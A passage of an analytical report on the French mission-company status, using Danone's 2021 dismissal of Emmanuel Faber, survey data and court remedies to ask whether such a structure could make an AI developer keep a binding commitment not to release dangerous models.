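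The shareholder meeting due on 29 April may also have mattered, because five directors needed votes there. Barilla, Cabanis, Landel and Serpil Timuray were seeking new terms, and Schnepp needed shareholders to confirm his appointment. This gave them a personal reason to end the dispute before the meeting, but whether it influenced any of them is unknown.

### The dismissal

The board met on Sunday 14 March, reconsidered the arrangement it had made 13 days earlier and dismissed Faber from both jobs with immediate effect. Danone's annual filing lists the 14th as the end of his mandate, but several accounts, including Christie's, give the date as 15 March, the day Danone announced the decision.

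Danone announced Faber's removal in milder terms in English than in French. Danone (2021) stated in its English press release that Faber "will step down", but in the French one that the board "a mis fin aux fonctions" of Faber (ended his appointment). The French wording is the accurate one, since he had not offered to resign as chairman.

Schnepp became chairman, as Artisan had asked. In both versions of the announcement, Danone reaffirmed its commitment to combining economic performance with its model as a mission company. Bluebell said it was happy with the outcome so far and expected Schnepp to restore profitable growth "whilst also keeping focus on sustainability" (Das, *Danone Confirms Ousting Of Faber As Chairman And CEO After Activist Pressure*, wording slightly corrected).

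Nobody can say how most shareholders would have voted. Bivona called their support for Bluebell "overwhelming", but he had an interest in saying so. BlackRock, which had backed the mission status in 2020, disclosed only that it met Faber in February 2021 to discuss governance and strategy. Christie suspects that large investors who had promised to promote sustainability preferred not to be seen opposing Faber, even if they wanted him out.

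### The successors

Véronique Penchienati-Bosetta, the head of Danone's international business, became interim chief executive while the company searched for a permanent one. Shane Grant, the head of North America, became her deputy.

Shareholders had their first chance to vote on 29 April, more than six weeks after the dismissal. Danone (2021) reported that they approved every resolution. On 17 May the board chose Antoine de Saint-Affrique as chief executive, and Danone (2021) said he would start on 15 September. He had led the chocolate maker Barry Callebaut and earlier worked at Unilever. Both funds had asked for an outsider with this sort of background.

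In July Danone (2021) announced that all the directors who had dismissed Faber, except Schnepp and the two employee representatives, would leave the board by the 2023 shareholders' meeting. Riboud was among those leaving, although he kept the title of honorary chairman. The investors did not get everything they wanted, because Danone went ahead with Local First. The company later said that Local First had helped its 2021 results.

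### Who can dismiss whom in a French company

The directors could remove Faber so quickly because French law gives them that power and does not let a company take it away. Article L. 225-47 of the Commercial Code provides that the board elects its chairman and "may dismiss him at any time" (French Business Law's translation, *Article L225-47*). The law treats any clause to the contrary as unwritten. Article L. 225-55 also lets the board dismiss the chief executive at any time. Because Faber held both posts, the directors could remove him from both at one meeting.

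Shareholders have a similar power over the directors they elect. An ordinary shareholders' meeting, which decides by a simple majority of the votes cast, can remove a director at any time. *SA : articulation des principes du contradictoire et de libre révocabilité de l’administrateur*, a note by the law firm Soulier Avocats, explains that the meeting need not in principle give notice, pay compensation or justify its decision. The meeting can even remove a director when removal is not on the agenda. But the director now has a right to learn the reasons beforehand, and can go to court if shareholders abuse their power.

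According to its filing, Danone had no special rules of its own for appointing or replacing directors, apart from those for the two employee directors, whom staff bodies choose. Its articles capped a large shareholder's votes but did not make it harder for the board to change the company's leader.

The mission therefore never came up for decision. The board could split the top jobs, dismiss Faber and appoint his successors on its own. Shareholders needed only ordinary votes to replace the directors at later meetings. Changing the raison d'être or any of the four objectives would have required a supermajority vote to amend the articles, and neither fund asked for one.

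The mission committee had no vote on any of this. Its chair, Rose Marcario, could only protest in public. Offerlé quotes her prediction on social media that a capitalism serving many groups would win despite the greed of activist shareholders.

An AI developer with the same kind of board would face the same rules. It could write a stop obligation into its articles, but a clause guaranteeing the job of a chairman who insisted on obeying it would be void.

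## Did the mission status fail at Danone?

Within days of Faber's dismissal, commentators disagreed about what it meant. Some took it as proof that companies set aside their purpose once shareholders want more money. Others thought the dispute was about poor results and an isolated chief executive, and had little to do with the mission. Researchers at Mines Paris, where the idea of the mission company originated, concluded that the status had worked, because the commitments Faber introduced remained in place after he left.

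They were partly judging different things, since Danone's leadership, the text of its articles and its conduct could each change without the others. Faber lost both his jobs within a fortnight in March 2021. The text is still in force. Danone's conduct since then matters most to the farmers, employees and customers it had promised to help, but it is much harder to assess.

### Did the purpose give way to shareholders?

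Christie records that the *Financial Times* called Danone "a case study in the pitfalls of purpose". On 16 March 2021 Thomas Legrand, a political commentator on the radio station France Inter, asked what use the PACTE law was if a few short-sighted shareholders could get rid of managers with a different idea of the company. He did not yet know whether Faber had lost his job because of his character or his views, but he expected this to become clear soon and suggested watching whether Danone remained a mission company. *Activist funds & « Entreprise à missions »*, a Université de Montpellier booklet for management students, includes a translation of his commentary.

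Faber's record complicates this pessimistic view, which assumes that he put the mission first and his opponents put profit first. He announced up to 2,000 job cuts five months after shareholders adopted the mission. Estival pointed out in *Revue Projet* that Danone had paid €1.5 billion in dividends seven months before the announcement, and the management researcher Franck Aggeri added that the dividend had risen by 8 per cent. Faber defended the cuts as necessary for the company's survival. He may have been right, but the status's best-known champion was cutting jobs to restore Danone's margin while the company paid its shareholders more.

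A social commitment may also attract activists in the first place. *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms* (2020), by Mark DesJardine, Emilio Marti and Rodolphe Durand, analysed the campaigns of 506 activist investors in the United States. Georg Wernicke, a strategy professor at the business school HEC Paris, writes in the Université de Montpellier booklet that they found companies investing in sustainability may draw unwanted attention from such investors. The investors take the commitment as a warning that managers are spending money instead of raising the share price in the short term. DesJardine, Marti and Durand call this a "reaction cost" of signalling social responsibility.

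The timing at Danone fits the pattern, since Bluebell bought its shares in the year Danone adopted the mission. A fund that chose Danone for this reason would also have had little to gain by saying so, because shareholders had just approved the new articles almost unanimously. Even so, a pattern across American campaigns doesn't establish why Bluebell, a London fund, chose Danone. It is also weak evidence about the French status itself, because a chief executive who only gives speeches about sustainability may send investors much the same signal.

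Wernicke compared Faber with Paul Polman, the head of Unilever, who had left 29 months earlier after what Wernicke described as a shareholder rebellion. Bluebell had cited Unilever to Danone as a company that was both sustainable and more profitable. If Wernicke is right about Polman's departure, a good record on sustainability and profit did not protect Polman from shareholders either.

### Was the quarrel only about results and leadership?

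Christie doubts that activists would have succeeded at Danone if its shares had done better than its rivals'. She compares Danone with the oil company ExxonMobil, where a new fund called Engine No. 1 replaced three directors in 2021 despite owning only 0.02 per cent of the shares. Both companies had disappointed their shareholders financially, although Danone had an admired environmental record and Exxon a poor one. Engine No. 1 campaigned on climate change and said it expected to raise the share price. Christie concludes that most investors still care a great deal about returns, and that a strong commitment to sustainability does not protect a company from activists.

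A later campaign suggests that Bluebell did not object to environmental goals as such. In September 2021 it urged the board of the Belgian chemicals company Solvay to replace its chief executive, who had not stopped the company from discharging waste into the sea. The campaign was part of a programme in which Bluebell buys a single share in one company a year and presses it to behave better. But one share costs almost nothing, whereas Bluebell had real money at stake at Danone. Christie also notes that such campaigns can improve a fund's credibility.

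Other critics focused on Faber himself. Aggeri reported that colleagues found him authoritarian and that his repeated reorganisations had worn out the staff. Some also thought he had neglected daily management for political and intellectual debate. Franck Riboud had advised him to give up one of his two jobs. But the trade unions supported him. Afanasieva, in *Danone CEO exit gives France governance upgrade*, welcomed the dismissal and shared Artisan's objection to the compromise of 1 March. The business school INSEAD uses the case to teach students about sustainability as a "smokescreen for poor performance".

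Faber told a committee of the National Assembly that some directors had played an "unhealthy game" with the activists, which led to erratic decisions, as Wynne-Jones reports in *Former Danone CEO Hits Out At 'Unhealthy Game' Played With Activist Investors*. According to RetailDetail, he thought the manipulation went both ways, with funds influencing directors and directors encouraging the funds. He also argued that his critics had forgotten the state of the company when he took over in 2014. Faber had good reason to blame the board, as the funds did to blame him, but even he did not describe a simple contest between the mission and profit.

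Criticism of Faber's management is hard to separate completely from criticism of the mission. *Affaire Danone* (Petit, 2023) quotes a press report in which a Danone manager complained that when Faber visited a country, he went to see the farmers instead of reviewing the business. An investor would call that poor management, but Danone's articles commit it to supporting regenerative agriculture, and visiting farmers is an obvious way to start. A complaint about how a chief executive spends his time can therefore also be a complaint about how much of that time the mission should take.

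The argument about poor results therefore does not fully answer the pessimists. Christie expects investors to support social and environmental goals only if those goals do not reduce returns. If so, a company's purpose is safe only while profits are good, but it needs protection when they fall.

Still, neither fund asked Danone to give up an objective, whereas an AI developer's investors might ask it to drop a stop obligation. The campaign put pressure on the mission status, but Danone never had to choose between an objective and a large profit.

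### What did the mission committee do?

Five days after the dismissal, two Mines Paris researchers, Jérémy Lévêque and Blanche Segrestin, argued in *Le Monde* that it was too early to judge. They pointed out that removing the mission takes a two-thirds vote of shareholders, so it is much harder than removing a chief executive. They wrote that the real test would begin when the new managers proposed a strategy to satisfy investors.

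A year later they were much more confident. *La gouvernance de la société à mission* (Levillain, Hatchuel and colleagues, 2022), a journal article that Lévêque and Segrestin co-wrote, treated the crisis as a test of the status and found the status robust. The article draws on a series of interviews, which their conference paper from the same year, *The emergence of multipolar corporate governance*, describes further. The interviewees were members of the mission committee and management, including Faber and Pascal Lamy, who by then chaired the committee.

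They attribute three things to the mission and its committee:

- the committee made sure that Danone's commitment to the mission continued through the crisis;
- it began to act as a check on the board's decisions in all matters that affected the mission;
- it suggested a new way of holding the company to account for its response to the mission.

The committee had no veto, so it could only have checked the board through questions, access to documents and the possibility of a critical public report. Levillain and colleagues see this as the beginning of a "multipolar" system of corporate governance, in which people not elected by shareholders share the monitoring.

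The committee kept working after Faber was dismissed, so it probably did not exist only for his sake. By May 2021, within weeks of the dismissal, it had published its first report, and Lamy had replaced Marcario as its chair. Lamy said the report showed "how much work we have ahead of us". Danone (2021) announced that month that Ron Oswald, a prominent figure in the international trade union movement, would join the committee.

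The claim that the committee saved the mission is harder to accept. The board and both funds had endorsed the mission, and Schnepp told shareholders that the company remained committed to its purpose as a mission company, Just Food reports. The mission had no apparent opponent, so it might well have survived without the committee. The interviews may show how the committee's members and Danone's managers understood its influence, but both groups had reason to view that influence favorably.

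The researchers also had a stake in the model. Hatchuel and Segrestin had proposed the mission company, and in *Incorporating Purpose* Segrestin and colleagues write that the Notat and Senard report adopted their distinction between the enterprise and its legal form. Their findings may still be right, and their involvement may have helped them get interviews with people other researchers could not reach. They also acknowledge that greenwashing and conflicts of interest could weaken a mission committee. But their article appeared in July 2022, only four months after Danone's new chief executive had presented his strategy, when the test that Lévêque and Segrestin had set in *Le Monde* had barely begun.

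### Why the text survived

Danone's *By-laws* (2025) have changed very little in this respect. The version of 19 August 2025 still contains the same raison d'être and four objectives, with no figures or dates.

The two-thirds rule protects this text, and turnout at Danone's meetings gives an idea of how much. At the meeting of 23 April 2026, shareholders with 73.08 per cent of the capital were present or represented, according to Danone (2026). Ignoring double votes and the cap on large holdings, investors would have needed the following shares of Danone's capital to win:

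| Decision | Majority of the votes | Share of all Danone's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a director | More than half | About 37% |
| Remove or rewrite the mission | Two thirds | About 49% |
| Block a change to the mission | More than one third | About 24% |

Removing the mission would therefore have required the support of holders of another 12 per cent of the capital. That would have been hard for a small group to secure, but institutional investors held more than enough of Danone at the time of the crisis to remove the mission if they had agreed.

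Danone's shareholders did not try to remove the mission from the articles. Phitrust and several other investors proposed a change to the articles in April 2022, but it concerned when the honorary chairman could attend board meetings, according to PRI. Removing the mission would have brought bad publicity for little financial gain, because its objectives are so broad that managers can pursue almost any profitable strategy. That the mission survived is therefore weak evidence that the two-thirds rule works.

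Pioneers Post's *How ousted boss Emmanuel Faber future-proofed Danone's mission* (2021) was more optimistic. It predicted that the legal status would make it difficult for new executives to change course on sustainability, and compared the dismissal to changing a ship's captain but not the ship. The dismissal did leave Danone's articles of association unchanged, but executives could still change course by rewriting the company's strategy and sustainability targets, without asking shareholders to amend the articles.

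### How the new leaders treated the mission

A chief executive can considerably affect such decisions. Wernicke and two colleagues, Christophe Boone and Miha Sajko, studied 1,199 chief executives at 819 American companies. According to the article in the Montpellier booklet, they attributed nearly 30 per cent of the variation in companies' green actions to the chief executive's policies. If Danone is similar, Faber's departure could have changed its conduct a good deal even though its articles of association stayed the same.

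His successor, Antoine de Saint-Affrique, presented a plan called Renew Danone in March 2022. Danone says the plan aims to return the company to sustainable, profitable growth and link purpose more closely to performance. Two months later, in remarks Danone published, de Saint-Affrique said he had appointed a new head of human resources to make the company's culture "more performance orientated" without losing its "clear sense of mission". In February 2023 the company replaced its sustainability plan with the Danone Impact Journey, organised around health, nature, and people and communities. The next stage of Renew, announced in June 2024, added "proactive portfolio management", which usually means buying and selling brands.

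Such sales can make it hard to tell whether a company is fulfilling its mission. If Danone sells a brand of sugary desserts, for instance, its remaining products are healthier on average, but people can keep buying the same desserts from the new owner. The sale would help Danone meet a target even if nobody's diet improved.

The new leaders have not restored Danone's earlier profit margins. Danone reports a recurring operating margin of 13.4 per cent for 2025, up from 13.0 per cent in 2024 but still below the 14 per cent for which investors had attacked Faber. He had hoped to reach 15 per cent from 2022. Petit blames the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and inflation for weak results in the first two years after the campaign. These figures are not evidence that Danone gave up its mission in return for unusually high margins.

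### Targets and results up to 2026

Danone reached one of Faber's goals after he left. In 2015 he had set out to obtain B Corp certification for every part of the company by 2025. B Corp is a private label, separate from the French status, for companies that pass an assessment of their social and environmental practices. Petit found that certified businesses accounted for 70 per cent of Danone's sales volume by 2023. In October 2024 the certifying organisation, B Lab, decided that Danone met the extra requirements for companies with revenue of $5 billion or more (B Lab, 2025). Danone's *Taking our goals from commitment to action* reports that the company obtained worldwide certification in 2025.

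This is good evidence that the new leaders continued an expensive commitment, since they could have dropped it without a shareholder vote. It is less useful for judging the mission, because B Lab assesses general practices, while a mission company's verifier has to assess the objectives in its articles. OneStop ESG's *How Danone Is Rebuilding Food Sustainability Around Health, Farmers and Nature* also questions what the label means when one multinational carries so much weight among certified companies.

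B Lab's review lists the main targets behind Danone's sustainability plan. They include:

- by 2025, to keep at least 85 per cent of the volume of its dairy products, plant-based products and drinks at 3.5 stars or more on the Health Star Rating, a scale for nutritional quality;
- by 2025, to source 30 per cent of its key ingredients directly from farms that have begun to adopt regenerative agriculture;
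- by 2025, to support social businesses that provide 20 million people with safe drinking water;
- by 2030, to cut methane emissions from its fresh milk by 30 per cent;
- by 2030, to make all its packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable.

These targets are far more precise than the articles, but some are undemanding. Danone could meet the health target just by maintaining its existing quality, and a farm counted towards the agriculture target as soon as it began to change. None of the targets on B Lab's list gave employees more influence over decisions, which is the third objective in the articles. However, Danone says it has broken each of the four objectives into operational goals with annual milestones.

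Danone promised that by 2025 none of its key commodities, such as soy, palm oil and cocoa, would come from newly cleared forest. The *EU code of conduct 2025 report* (2025), part of a European scheme of voluntary commitments, says 93 per cent met that standard in 2024. Danone had one year left to deal with the remaining 7 per cent, which is likely to be the hardest to trace. It did not postpone the deadline in the *EU code of conduct 2026 report* (2026).

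According to Petit, Danone's own mission committee found that the company met or exceeded its targets in both 2021 and 2022, and recommended raising some of them, especially those on protecting vulnerable people in its supply chain. This could mean that Danone did very well or that it had set itself easy targets. Petit's account also calls for some caution, because it gives two wrong dates for Faber's dismissal and its bibliography lists only the committee's 2021 report. According to OneStop ESG, the committee reported in April 2026 that Danone had met or exceeded "most" of its objectives for the period to 2025, which implies that it missed at least one.

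### Who has been judging Danone

The committee that reached these verdicts has seven members, down from the original ten. Marcario and Sharan Burrow have left, as has Rajiv Shah, the head of the Rockefeller Foundation, whom WBCSD listed as a member in 2020. Lamy is still the chair, and Oswald is still a member. Danone's published list also includes one employee, Rebecca Stratton, and one Danone director, Lise Kingo.

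Kingo chairs the board's committee on social responsibility, which, according to B Lab, reviews Danone's non-financial reporting. She therefore helps supervise the company's sustainability work as a director and judge it as a member of the mission committee. This gives the mission committee a well-informed member with direct access to the board, but it also creates the kind of conflict of interest that Levillain and colleagues warned about.

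The independent verifier should provide a more detached judgment. Because the status took effect in July 2020, Danone should have received a first opinion by January 2022, a second by January 2024 and a third by January 2026. Danone says the verifier checks the committee's report at least every two years, but the law requires the verifier to judge the objectives themselves. Danone still uses the title, but it could do so even after an unfavourable opinion, because only a court can order it to stop.

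In 2026 Danone began a new phase of its sustainability plan, which runs to 2030. It reset some running totals to zero, including the number of people screened for iron deficiency and anaemia, which had reached 3.1 million in 2025. This is stricter than counting old screenings towards the new target. But one of the new health measures makes comparison harder. It tracks the share of Danone's most widely distributed products, across eight of its business units, that earn at least 3.5 stars, whereas the 2025 target was based on sales volume. Each product on the list now counts equally, however much of it Danone sells.

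## Does the status make companies give up business?

Danone kept its mission without having to turn down a large profit for it. An AI developer bound by a stop obligation might have to turn one down, so it matters whether other mission companies have sacrificed revenue. In a survey published in November 2026, 38 per cent of respondents said their company had given something up for its mission. But the association behind the survey exists to promote the status, and a small firm that turns away one client gives up far less than an AI laboratory would by withholding its best model.

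### Who has adopted the status

France had 88 mission companies at the end of 2020, more than 200 by early July 2021 (according to the CFDT), and 731 in September 2022. Levillain and colleagues put the number above 2,000 in May 2025. *Sociétés à mission : la preuve par les impacts* (2026), an article on the French news site Mediatico, gives more than 2,600 for November 2026.

Most mission companies are small. *La société à mission, une entreprise au service d’un développement durable ?* (Colla, de Géry and Lemmet, 2021) reports that two thirds of the first 88 had fewer than 50 employees and about four fifths were service businesses. One in five had been a mission company since it was founded. By September 2022, the share with fewer than 50 employees had risen to almost four fifths.

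Large companies have been more hesitant. *Repenser la place des entreprises dans la société* (Rocher and Mialon, 2021), a report to the government, drew on interviews with more than 200 people, many of whom saw legal and reputational risks in the new provisions but no clear benefit. The larger adopters include Danone, Maif and the French arms of two accounting networks, KPMG and BDO. BDO France took the status in November 2021 (Choiseul and BDO France, 2026). Colla and colleagues add that some of the first large adopters were mutual societies, whose culture was already close to that of a mission company.

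Many mission companies may also have more patient owners than Danone had. *Évolution de l'actionnariat dans les sociétés à mission* (Hollandts, Baudoux and colleagues, 2025) covers the shareholders of 102 mission companies between 2014 and 2021. Ownership tended to become more concentrated and more stable after a company adopted the status, and employees and public bodies held a larger share. A company with a few like-minded owners can refuse a contract with little risk of an activist campaign. However, the study includes less than three years after the PACTE law, which is too short a time to tell whether the status led to these changes in ownership or whether owners of this kind were more likely to choose it.

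### What companies say they gave up

The survey was part of the study that the CEM published with KPMG and Mines Paris. The study draws on about 500 responses to two questionnaires, 40 individual interviews and an analysis of 500 missions, Carenews reports. Mediatico gives these results from the questionnaires:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Gave something up for the mission | 38% |
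| Gave up a client | 24% |
| Gave up selling a product or service | 15% |
| Developed a new product or service as part of the mission | 57% |
| Satisfied with the change in revenue since adopting the status | 81% |
| Satisfied with the change in operating profit (EBITDA) | 67% |
| More attractive as an employer | 74% |
| Better image or reputation | 77% |

The 15 per cent who gave up a product or service came closest to doing what a stop obligation would require. Refusing a client is usually easier, since a consultancy with a hundred clients can do without one. The published results don't show how much money these decisions cost. If four fifths of respondents are content with their revenue, the losses were probably small, or the companies made them up elsewhere. Almost four times as many respondents had launched something new for the mission as had withdrawn something, so for most of them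 the mission created business more than it limited it.

These figures are also self-reported, and the companies did not answer anonymously. An online questionnaire from the Communauté des entreprises à mission (CEM) appears to belong to this study. It asks managers and employees for their name, email address and position. The CEM promises to use these details only to confirm where the answers came from, and to destroy them by the end of 2026. Even so, it is rather awkward for a manager to tell an association of mission companies that the mission has changed nothing.

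Companies that are proud of a sacrifice may also have been more willing to answer. The 500 responses cover at most a fifth of all mission companies. Even if every response came from a different company and all of them answered this question, 38 per cent would be about 190 companies and 15 per cent about 75. Companies that didn't take part may have given up business too, but nobody knows how many.

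The survey also lacks a comparison with ordinary companies, which turn clients away too. A founder who refuses to work for an arms manufacturer might have refused before putting a mission in the articles. The survey can therefore show that mission companies sometimes forgo business, but not that the status is the reason.

Other partners in the study besides the CEM also had reason to hope for good results. KPMG (2024) describes the firm's own decision to become a mission company in France. FIR's *La société à mission* (2023), a guide for responsible investors, lists Blanche Segrestin of Mines Paris as both co-head of the research chair that took part in the study and a member of the CEM's scientific committee. These ties don't make the figures wrong, and a partner set on flattering the status would probably not have chosen a result in which about three fifths of respondents reported no sacrifice.

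### Missions that grow with sales

Those three fifths may not have failed at anything, because many missions never require a sacrifice. In his introduction to the 2021 report, Bris Rocher, who runs the cosmetics group Rocher, argued that a company should build its business so that its social impact grows with its revenue. Levillain and colleagues describe a family-owned company that works on malnutrition. It meets one of its nine commitments by selling more, because the commitment is to "develop its activities by commercializing products and services" that bring improvements and come out of its own research.

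BDO France is in a similar position. Audrey Leroy, the partner who chairs its mission committee, also runs its sustainability consulting. She writes that social and environmental responsibility increasingly determines how competitive a company is. If clients agree, BDO's mission helps her department's business.

A stop obligation, by contrast, would tend to apply when obeying it cost the most, because the more capable a model is, the more a developer can earn from it and the more likely it is to fail a safety test. Most of French companies' experience since 2019 has been with easier missions.

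### Do mission companies follow the rules?

The law's reporting duties cost much less than giving up a product, but companies have not always met them. KPMG's *Panorama des Sociétés à Mission* (2023) examined 50 mission companies whose committees had published a report by 22 September 2022. The verifier's opinion, which the law requires companies to attach, was missing from 56 per cent of the reports, and KPMG concluded that too few companies complied.

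Of the opinions KPMG found, 98 per cent were favourable. They cannot all have come from the reports, because a rate of 98 per cent requires at least 40 opinions and, assuming one report per company, only 22 reports contained one. KPMG must have found others elsewhere, perhaps on the companies' websites. Many of the opinions missing from the reports therefore probably existed, but the companies had not attached them. Some reports may also have lacked an opinion because they came out before the first check was due.

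So the 56 per cent looks more like careless paperwork than a widespread refusal to be checked. It's still a poor sign, because attaching a document is easy and shareholders who don't receive the opinion at their annual meeting may never look for it. KPMG's sample also left out every company that had not published a committee report, and those companies are unlikely to be the most careful.

The results Mediatico reported from the 2026 study include no newer figure for missing or unfavourable opinions. The number of mission companies has more than tripled since KPMG collected its data, so the old rates may no longer hold. KPMG expected that the share of favourable opinions might change.

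### Vague objectives and good publicity

A favourable opinion means little if the objective was easy to meet. KPMG judged that only 40 per cent of the companies had a mission both demanding and specific to their main business. Half had planned beyond the short term for at least one operational target, and fewer than a third of those had planned four or more years ahead.

In the 2026 study, 68 per cent of the missions analysed had at least one objective directly linked to the company's line of business. That is a looser test than KPMG's, since a bank with one objective about lending and three about office life would meet it. The two figures therefore don't show that missions have improved.

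Colla and colleagues argued in 2021 that the raison d'être and the objectives looked like declarations of intent, when they should have been precise, quantified duties that could bind shareholders and managers. Because each company picks its own objectives, customers cannot compare mission companies. The only penalty the law specifically provides is the loss of the title, which mainly hurts a company's reputation. Colla and colleagues doubted that these conditions were enough to prevent "fairwashing", in which a company uses a social commitment mainly to improve its image.

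Employees had similar suspicions even before the first companies took the status. Colla and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 1,500 people at companies with more than 500 staff, in which over two thirds saw a raison d'être as primarily a communication exercise. Several of Rocher and Mialon's interviewees also thought the new provisions were too loose to be credible. *Is the mission-driven company doomed to be an island*, an article written after the Danone affair, reports that some regard the mission company as a legitimate innovation and others as a mystification. The 77 per cent of respondents who reported a better image in 2026 don't show which view is right, since a company's image can improve even if its conduct doesn't.

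Supporters reply that a mission may be vague for a good reason. Lévêque, Segrestin and Levillain (2023), in *Formuler une promesse dans un contexte de grand challenge*, analysed the missions of some of the first adopters and found many commitments they call "not-yet-designed". In these, a company promises to work on a problem it does not yet know how to solve, so it can't honestly name a figure or a date. Lévêque and colleagues accept that such missions vary in credibility, and look to the mission committee to keep the company to its promise as its knowledge grows.

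In *Qui parle au nom des entreprises ?*, a 2026 editorial in the journal *L'Économie politique*, Kalinowski reports a related answer from the researcher Pablo Maria. At best, Maria says, a demanding mission creates a gap between what a company does now and what it has promised. The company then has to learn, and sometimes has to admit that it has not yet succeeded.

This is a fair defence of ambitious missions, but it is hard to reconcile with KPMG's 98 per cent figure. If many companies had set goals they didn't know how to reach, verifiers should have recorded more failures. The verifiers may have given credit for serious effort, as the rules partly allow. A developer that promises not to release a dangerous model has no such excuse for vagueness, because it already knows how to keep that promise.

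### What the 2026 proposals would change

The CEM presented a programme of reforms with its study, five months before the presidential election. It wants a common European model and several changes in France. In January, Potier, Duverger and colleagues (2026) proposed a more drastic step, obliging large companies to adopt a mission, in *Pour un nouvel esprit d’entreprise*, a report by the think tank Fondation Jean-Jaurès and the Socialist group in the National Assembly.

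| Proposal | Proposed by | Effect on the status |
|---|---|---|
| Give companies time to correct objectives that the verifier finds they have missed | CEM | Loosens it |
| Create a simpler route to the status for small companies | CEM | Loosens it |
| Open the status to more legal forms, such as public commercial bodies and joint farming groups | CEM | Widens it without changing the checks |
| Recognise the status in public procurement and favour missions in state aid | CEM | Leaves the checks alone but makes the title more valuable |
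| Oblige large companies to adopt a mission and discuss it at the annual meeting | Potier and colleagues | Tightens the law for large companies but may weaken the title |

Giving companies time to correct a missed objective is reasonable for most missions. A food company whose suppliers lose a harvest should not have to defend its title in court straight away. A correction period might also make verifiers stricter, because an unfavourable opinion would do less immediate harm to the client that pays them. For a stop obligation, though, it would be close to useless. A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has released them for anyone to download, and a company that sells access to a dangerous model could earn money for months before correcting the breach.

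The simpler route would matter to AI start-ups, many of which have few employees and so already qualify for lighter checks. If it removed more of the monitoring, an AI laboratory could call itself a mission company with hardly anyone checking whether it kept its safety promise.

By contrast, a developer that sold a lot to the state could lose more business if it lost the title, so it would have more reason to satisfy its verifier. It would also have more reason to choose objectives it was certain to meet.

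The proposals made in 2021 were stricter. Rocher and Mialon wanted mission companies to publish a standardised sustainability report and to invite competing bids when choosing a verifier. For companies in general, they proposed tying at least 20 per cent of variable pay to objective non-financial criteria linked to the raison d'être. Colla and colleagues went further, suggesting measurable objectives within a common framework and an autonomous body to award the title. A rule on pay might strengthen a stop obligation most, because managers whose bonuses depend on revenue lose money when they hold back a model.

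Compulsory missions would test the status on companies that never wanted it. *L’Economie sociale et solidaire (ESS) n’a pas vocation à rendre le capitalisme* (Amblard, 2026) describes Éric Delannoy's reply to the Jean-Jaurès report. Delannoy would rather combine the best of the social economy and the market than constrain companies. In practice, a legal duty to have a mission can't give companies the conviction that may have led some of today's adopters to turn clients away. Unless the law also prescribed what a mission must cover, a large AI developer could comply with a mission that doesn't mention dangerous models.

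## What can a court do when a French company breaks its mission?

Even a precise mission needs someone who can enforce it. Ordinary company law offers three remedies besides the loss of the title, but it is uncertain how well any of them would work when a company breaks its mission.

| Remedy | Who can ask for it | What they have to show | What the judge can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the title | The public prosecutor or any interested person | A missing legal condition, or a verifier's finding that the company is not meeting an objective | The company must stop calling itself a mission company |
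| Directors' liability | The company, a shareholder acting for it or, in narrow cases, an outsider | A breach of the articles, a loss, and a link between them | Damages |
| Annulment | A person harmed by the breach, if the company is an SAS (explained below) whose articles allow it | The breach affected the decision, and annulment would not cost the company too much | The decision loses its legal effect |
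| Urgent order | A person with an interest in the matter | Imminent harm or a clearly unlawful situation | A temporary measure, such as suspending the act |

No French court appears to have issued a reported ruling on a breach of mission in the more than seven years since the PACTE law. In *Les sociétés à mission*, Desbarats (2021) thought only case law would show what the label means for the liability of companies and their managers. Devouge and Boussadia (2026), in the practitioner guide *Corporate Governance 2026*, still describe withdrawal of the status and claims for damages as potential consequences of a breach.

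French courts have ruled on claims under the duty of vigilance, a separate law that requires large companies to plan against serious harm to people and the environment. In March 2026 a Paris court partly upheld claims against the cosmetics company Yves Rocher by campaign groups, a trade union and former employees of a Turkish subsidiary. Outsiders can therefore win in France when a statute gives them a clear basis for their claim.

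The mission company may also be too young to have produced a ruling. France opened its "social and solidarity economy", a sector of cooperatives, associations and similar bodies, to commercial companies in 2014. The law professor David Hiez (2023) reports that a court first checked a commercial company's right to that label in April 2023, almost nine years later, in a case brought by a regional body for the sector.

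### Losing the title

Article L. 210-11 of the Commercial Code lets the public prosecutor or "any interested person" apply to the president of the court in urgent proceedings. French Business Law's *Article L210-11 of the French Commercial code* gives two possible grounds:

- the company does not meet one of the conditions for the status in article L. 210-10;
- the verifier's opinion concludes that the company is not meeting one or more of its objectives.

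The first ground covers failings such as having no mission committee, or having one with no employee on it. An applicant could prove many of these from public documents. KPMG found companies that had not attached a verifier's opinion to their committee's report, and some of them may have been open to such a claim.

Breaking an objective does not satisfy the first ground, because article L. 210-10 only requires a company to state its objectives and have them checked. Someone with clear proof of a breach would therefore have to wait for the verifier's next check, possibly for years. If the verifier then could not reach a conclusion, the second ground would fail too.

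Parliament first considered an even narrower sanction. In September 2018, *Amendement no 2422* (Dubost and Lescure, 2018) proposed letting courts end a company's mission status, but only if its committee had neglected its monitoring duties for two financial years in a row. The version the Assemblée nationale considered the following March added a second ground, an unfavourable opinion from the verifier.

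Dubost and Lescure wanted interested outsiders to have the same access to the court as the prosecutor. French law opens the court to more people than Delaware law does, since Delaware lets only stockholders with a large enough holding sue over how a PBC balances interests. The article does not define an interested person. An employee, a competitor or an association that campaigns on the subject of the mission might qualify, but no ruling settles this.

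If the application succeeds, the judge can order the company's legal representative to remove the words "société à mission" from all its documents and electronic media. The judge can add a penalty (*astreinte*), such as a sum for each day of delay, but the company can avoid paying it by dropping the title. Article L. 210-11 does not authorize the judge to make the company keep its promise, compensate anyone or hand over what it earned from the breach. The objectives remain in the company's articles of association until shareholders vote to remove them.

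Losing the title could still harm the company. According to La Gazette (2021), a magazine for local government, the company has to file the change with the registry, and its image may suffer. Bouteille (2020), in *Les conséquences des innovations de la loi Pacte*, adds that customers might leave and that investors could make their investment conditional on the status. Writing such a condition into a contract could make losing the title a substantial financial penalty, but the law does not require anyone to do so.

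### Making directors pay

A company's mission is part of its articles of association, and directors can be personally liable for breaching them. Article L. 225-251 of the Commercial Code, which La Gazette quotes, makes the directors and chief executive of a public limited company liable to the company and to outsiders for breaches of the articles and for mismanagement. Desbarats lists similar rules for other types of company.

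The claimant has to prove a breach, a loss and a causal link between them. Bouteille points out that vague objectives can make even the breach hard to prove, because a manager can usually defend a decision as a reasonable compromise between broad aims.

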